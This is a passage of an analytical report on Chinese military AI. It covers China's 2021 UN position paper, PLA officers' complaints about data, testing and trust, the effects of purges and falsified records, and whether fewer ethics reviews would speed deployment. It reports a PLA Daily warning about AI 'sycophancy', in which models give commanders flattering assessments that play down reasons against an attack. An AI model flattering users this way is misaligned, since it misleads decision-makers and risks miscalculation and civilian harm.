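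This record makes it hard to argue that the United States accepts limits while China refuses them. But UN votes are poor evidence of what happens inside either military. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons stayed in force while American diplomats were voting no.

### Diplomacy or real concern

The 2021 paper can be read as an attempt to restrain China's rivals, above all the United States, and the text gives this reading considerable support. China asks "especially major countries" not to seek absolute military advantage, which would suit a government that thinks its main rival is ahead. It also asks countries to stop "overstretching the notion of national security" and to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. These requests are unusual in a paper on the ethics of weapons, but they make sense as a complaint about American limits on selling advanced chips to China.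 The ban that China supports would also require the PLA to give up almost nothing.

The other reading is that the paper reflects real concern. The best evidence for this is that Chinese military writers had raised moral and legal objections of their own. Fedasiuk and colleagues also cite earlier CSET research in which PLA officers and defence engineers worried that AI could weaken China's air defences and leave less time to respond to an attack. The position paper similarly warns of miscalculation and escalation. China has also repeated its demand for human control for years, including in the statement on nuclear weapons, where it accepted a limit on itself as well as asking others to accept one.

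The two readings are compatible. A government that fears American AI will be used against it has a sincere reason to want limits on the technology, and an equally good reason to word those limits so that its own projects can continue. The diplomatic reading explains more of the details, particularly the narrow definition and the passage on technology barriers. But even if the paper is wholly sincere, it gives the PLA no procedure to follow, so it can't show how constrained the PLA is. The drafting that follows the November agreement should be a better test of China's intentions, because a treaty definition broad enough to include the recallable drone would restrict weapons that the PLA may want.

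## Distrust of AI and of officers inside the Chinese military

Chinese officers and defence engineers regularly publish complaints about military AI, including their own country's, and few concern ethics reviews. The fullest account of these complaints in English is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 came from companies, a ministry and authors who gave no affiliation.

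Most of these authors thought the United States was ahead, so around the time of Chaillan's interview, Chinese specialists were telling each other nearly the opposite of what he said. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, though Bresnick thought this was perhaps an overstatement.

### What the Chinese specialists complained about

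Many of the complaints were about trust. People can't follow how neural networks reach their conclusions, so commanders have no good way to check their recommendations. The authors worried that commanders would therefore ignore them. They also worried that people might lose control of AI systems, that the systems could hit civilians or friendly troops, and that a mistake could start or widen a war. Some pointed out that AI cannot make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants.

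Other complaints were about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it, which introduces errors and makes the data hard to share. Others said the PLA keeps poor track of its data, so neither its units nor its suppliers know what is available. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, which leaves it with little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Even a war might not provide much useful data, because AI often learns from correctly labelled examples, and an enemy would try to cause labelling errors.

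The authors also criticized the PLA's technical standards and its testing and evaluation. Without shared standards, they said, developers work in "scattered and chaotic conditions" and build equipment that doesn't work together. They complained that testing is expensive and lacks standards, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Testing the parts isn't enough either. A drone that flies well alone may fail in a swarm, so the PLA would have to test the drone and then the swarm.

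Bresnick cautions that many of the authors work outside the PLA, and that even those inside it may not know about classified projects or be free to discuss them. They may also censor themselves, and he does not claim that they influence policy.

His method adds some uncertainty. Because open criticism can damage a Chinese author's career, he counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, so an author who called for better sensors was taken to think the PLA's sensors were poor. That is reasonable, but people also recommend improvements to things that work. His search terms paired AI with words such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which probably turned up a disproportionate share of authors who worry about escalation. Censorship would hide complaints, but researchers who want funding have a reason to exaggerate how far behind they are. The majority view is therefore good evidence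 of what these people were willing to write, but much weaker evidence that the United States was actually ahead.

### What Chinese military publications have said since

The articles Bresnick reviewed end in December 2022, just as chatbots were becoming widely known. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. They found many of the same complaints, particularly about scarce data, along with worries about officers who don't understand AI and about models that produce made-up facts.

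Wang and colleagues also found that units in several regions reported using AI to manage logistics. But they found only conceptual discussion, and no concrete applications, of using AI to speed up commanders' decisions or to coordinate many machines at once. Some applications may be secret.

Unlike Bresnick, Wang and colleagues at RAND found little about escalation or loss of control. Chinese military writers may have lost interest in these risks, but the difference could also come from the choice of articles, since the RAND team read mostly technical journals and did not search for "strategic stability". The team says it can't tell why the subject is missing, and suggests that the discussion may be classified or left to civilians. Whatever the reason, the worries about escalation in Bresnick's sample may not be typical of PLA writing on AI.

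The warnings continued in June 2026, though, when PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, warned about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to give users the answers they want. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called this a "severe threat". For example, a commander who already favours an attack might ask a model for an assessment and get one that plays down the reasons against it. The newspaper said this could lead to miscalculation, heavier losses and collateral damage.

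PLA Daily has also insisted for years that AI must not take over from commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched about 57,000 of its articles by keyword. The number stating that a human commander makes the final decision or is responsible for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled in the same period, so most of that rise reflects more writing on the subject. But the newspaper kept stating the principle as its enthusiasm for AI grew.

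The principle of human command is the closest thing in this material to an ethics constraint. The newspaper's usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war, which resembles the American principle that people stay answerable for military AI. It also matches China's official commitments to human control. But newspaper articles are not orders, and Lim treats them as evidence of what the institution is willing to endorse, adding that they can't reveal what officers privately believe.

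### Commissars, purges and false reports

The PLA has a dual command structure, in which a military commander works alongside a political commissar who represents the Party. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this structure could cause confusion in combat and limit rapid response. Party leaders see the structure as a strength because it reinforces their control.

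AI decision support systems are meant to save time, but they save little if the commander and commissar then spend an hour arguing over the plan. Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, expects AI weapons to make the problem of commissars worse, according to The Washington Times (2025). Junior officers also gain little from fast advice if they have to ask permission before acting on it. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* says centralized decision-making may keep the PLA from making full use of decision support.

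Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to struggle with joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and other services fight together, and with hitting targets it has not planned for. AI could help with both, but only if the services share their data, which the authors Bresnick cites say the services find difficult. The evidence from Jones and colleagues is slanted because they set out to find weaknesses and drew partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, India and other places that have reason to see the PLA as a threat.

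The purges have made the command problem worse. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counts more than 100 senior officers purged or missing since 2022. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August, according to Lim, only two of the Commission's seven members remained: Xi Jinping and a career discipline-inspection officer who had never commanded troops in the field.

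Lim argues that the purges could also make the PLA's AI less reliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to report that everything is going well. Decision support software uses their reports as records of readiness, supplies and training, and then gives bad advice that looks objective. The Commission evidently worries about false reporting, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

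The PLA buys software that predicts when equipment will fail, and such software typically learns from repair records. Jones and colleagues list fabricated maintenance books among the effects of corruption in the PLA. If mechanics record repairs they never made, the software will learn from false data. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this problem.

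Lim gives no case of a Chinese AI system that failed this way, so his argument is a prediction. It is also mainly about software quality. False records would make the PLA's software worse, but they would not necessarily make the PLA slower to buy or install it.

### Whether distrust slows AI down or speeds it up

Leaders who don't trust their officers might want more automation. Probasco and colleagues write that decision support systems are particularly important to the PLA because it sees them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This claim has less support than it first appears to. Their study is about purchasing requests, but the footnote for this claim cites *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, an essay that Bresnick, one of the study's three authors, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2024. Later in the study they say only that the PLA "may be" particularly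 interested in the systems for this reason.

Bresnick, Probasco and Cole McFaul made the argument more forcefully in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026). They wrote that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and might be tempted to use AI in place of weak, inexperienced officers. They warned that relying too much on software could lead the PLA to misread an adversary's signals.

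The PLA openly criticizes its officers, using the phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. A decision support system is supposed to help with most of these tasks. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) suggests that continued corruption could also lead China's leaders to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal officers. But she reports that PLA researchers think such systems are a long way off and see political risk, unreliability and poor data as major obstacles.

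Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, for replacing commanders with AI, which he takes as a reason to doubt that such a policy would work. But the PLA could rely heavily on AI without contradicting the newspaper, because a weak officer who approves whatever the software recommends still formally makes the final decision.

The two kinds of distrust have opposite effects. Officers who distrust the software will use it less, while leaders who distrust their officers may want more of it. The following signs would help show which effect is stronger:

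| Where to look | Distrust is slowing AI | Distrust is speeding AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Small trials of command software lead nowhere | Operational units place large follow-on orders |
| Exercises | Officers ignore the software or wait for approval | Officers routinely act on its advice, or have to justify overriding it |
| Control | Commissars and higher headquarters add approvals | Headquarters uses the software to bypass officers |

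The public record covers little beyond small trials, the first stage of purchasing. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking field tests, exercises and deployments, and Nouwens suggests watching whether Chinese civilian organisations adopt similar decision-making software. The answer may also vary by task, since leaders who fear losing control could automate supply depots quickly but hesitate to let software direct missiles.

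### Whether fewer ethics reviews would make the PLA faster

Most of these obstacles would remain without ethics reviews because they are not ethics constraints. An army would still have to digitize its paper records, get its services to share data, and get its commissars to agree with its commanders.

The claim could still be right, because the US military has many of the same problems, as Bresnick says. If both militaries have messy data and sceptical operators, and only the Americans add ethics reviews, the Americans could still be slower. But this holds only if the reviews delay the United States more than China's own problems delay China, and neither delay has been measured. Bresnick thought that the shortage of military data, the quality of sensors, and weak standards and testing might be especially serious for China. The United States also has more operational experience to draw on.

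The US responsible-AI requirements include testing, so critics can count it as part of the burden that slows the Pentagon down. Chinese authors, however, complain that the PLA does too little testing, and that poor testing leaves people unable to trust AI systems. Bresnick concludes that soldiers would then use the systems badly or not at all.

Suppose a navy has software that recognizes 95% of warships but mistakes 5% of civilian ships for warships. In a strait with 20 warships and 980 civilian ships, it will correctly flag 19 warships and wrongly flag 49 civilian ships, so 72% of its alarms will be false. An officer who has heard only that the software is "95% accurate" will trust it far too much at first and, after a few false alarms, perhaps not at all. If he had seen the results of a realistic trial, he would have known what to expect. A navy that skips the trial to install the software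 sooner may therefore not get its officers to use it any sooner.

Distrust of AI may not stop a military from fielding poorly tested systems and accepting the accidents. It can order soldiers to use software they don't trust, and other soldiers will trust it too readily. The writers Bresnick cites also worried about automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine recommends. Early use would produce data that the PLA badly needs, and *China's AI Arsenal* argues that rapid experiments will speed up the PLA's learning even if some systems fail.

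How well this would work depends on the system. A military that loses a few cheap drones in a trial loses little money and may learn a lot. An error in nuclear early-warning software could start a war, and missiles that hit friendly ships would soon make commanders more cautious. A government that controls the press can probably hide accidents from the public more easily than the Pentagon can, but the crews would still know about them.

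The claim that China gains speed from weaker ethics is also most plausible here. If the PLA fielded a weapon that often mistakes civilians for soldiers, while the Pentagon held the same weapon back for more testing, weaker ethics constraints would have made the PLA faster. None of these studies documents such a case, and PLA Daily's June warning listed collateral damage among the dangers of AI that flatters its users.
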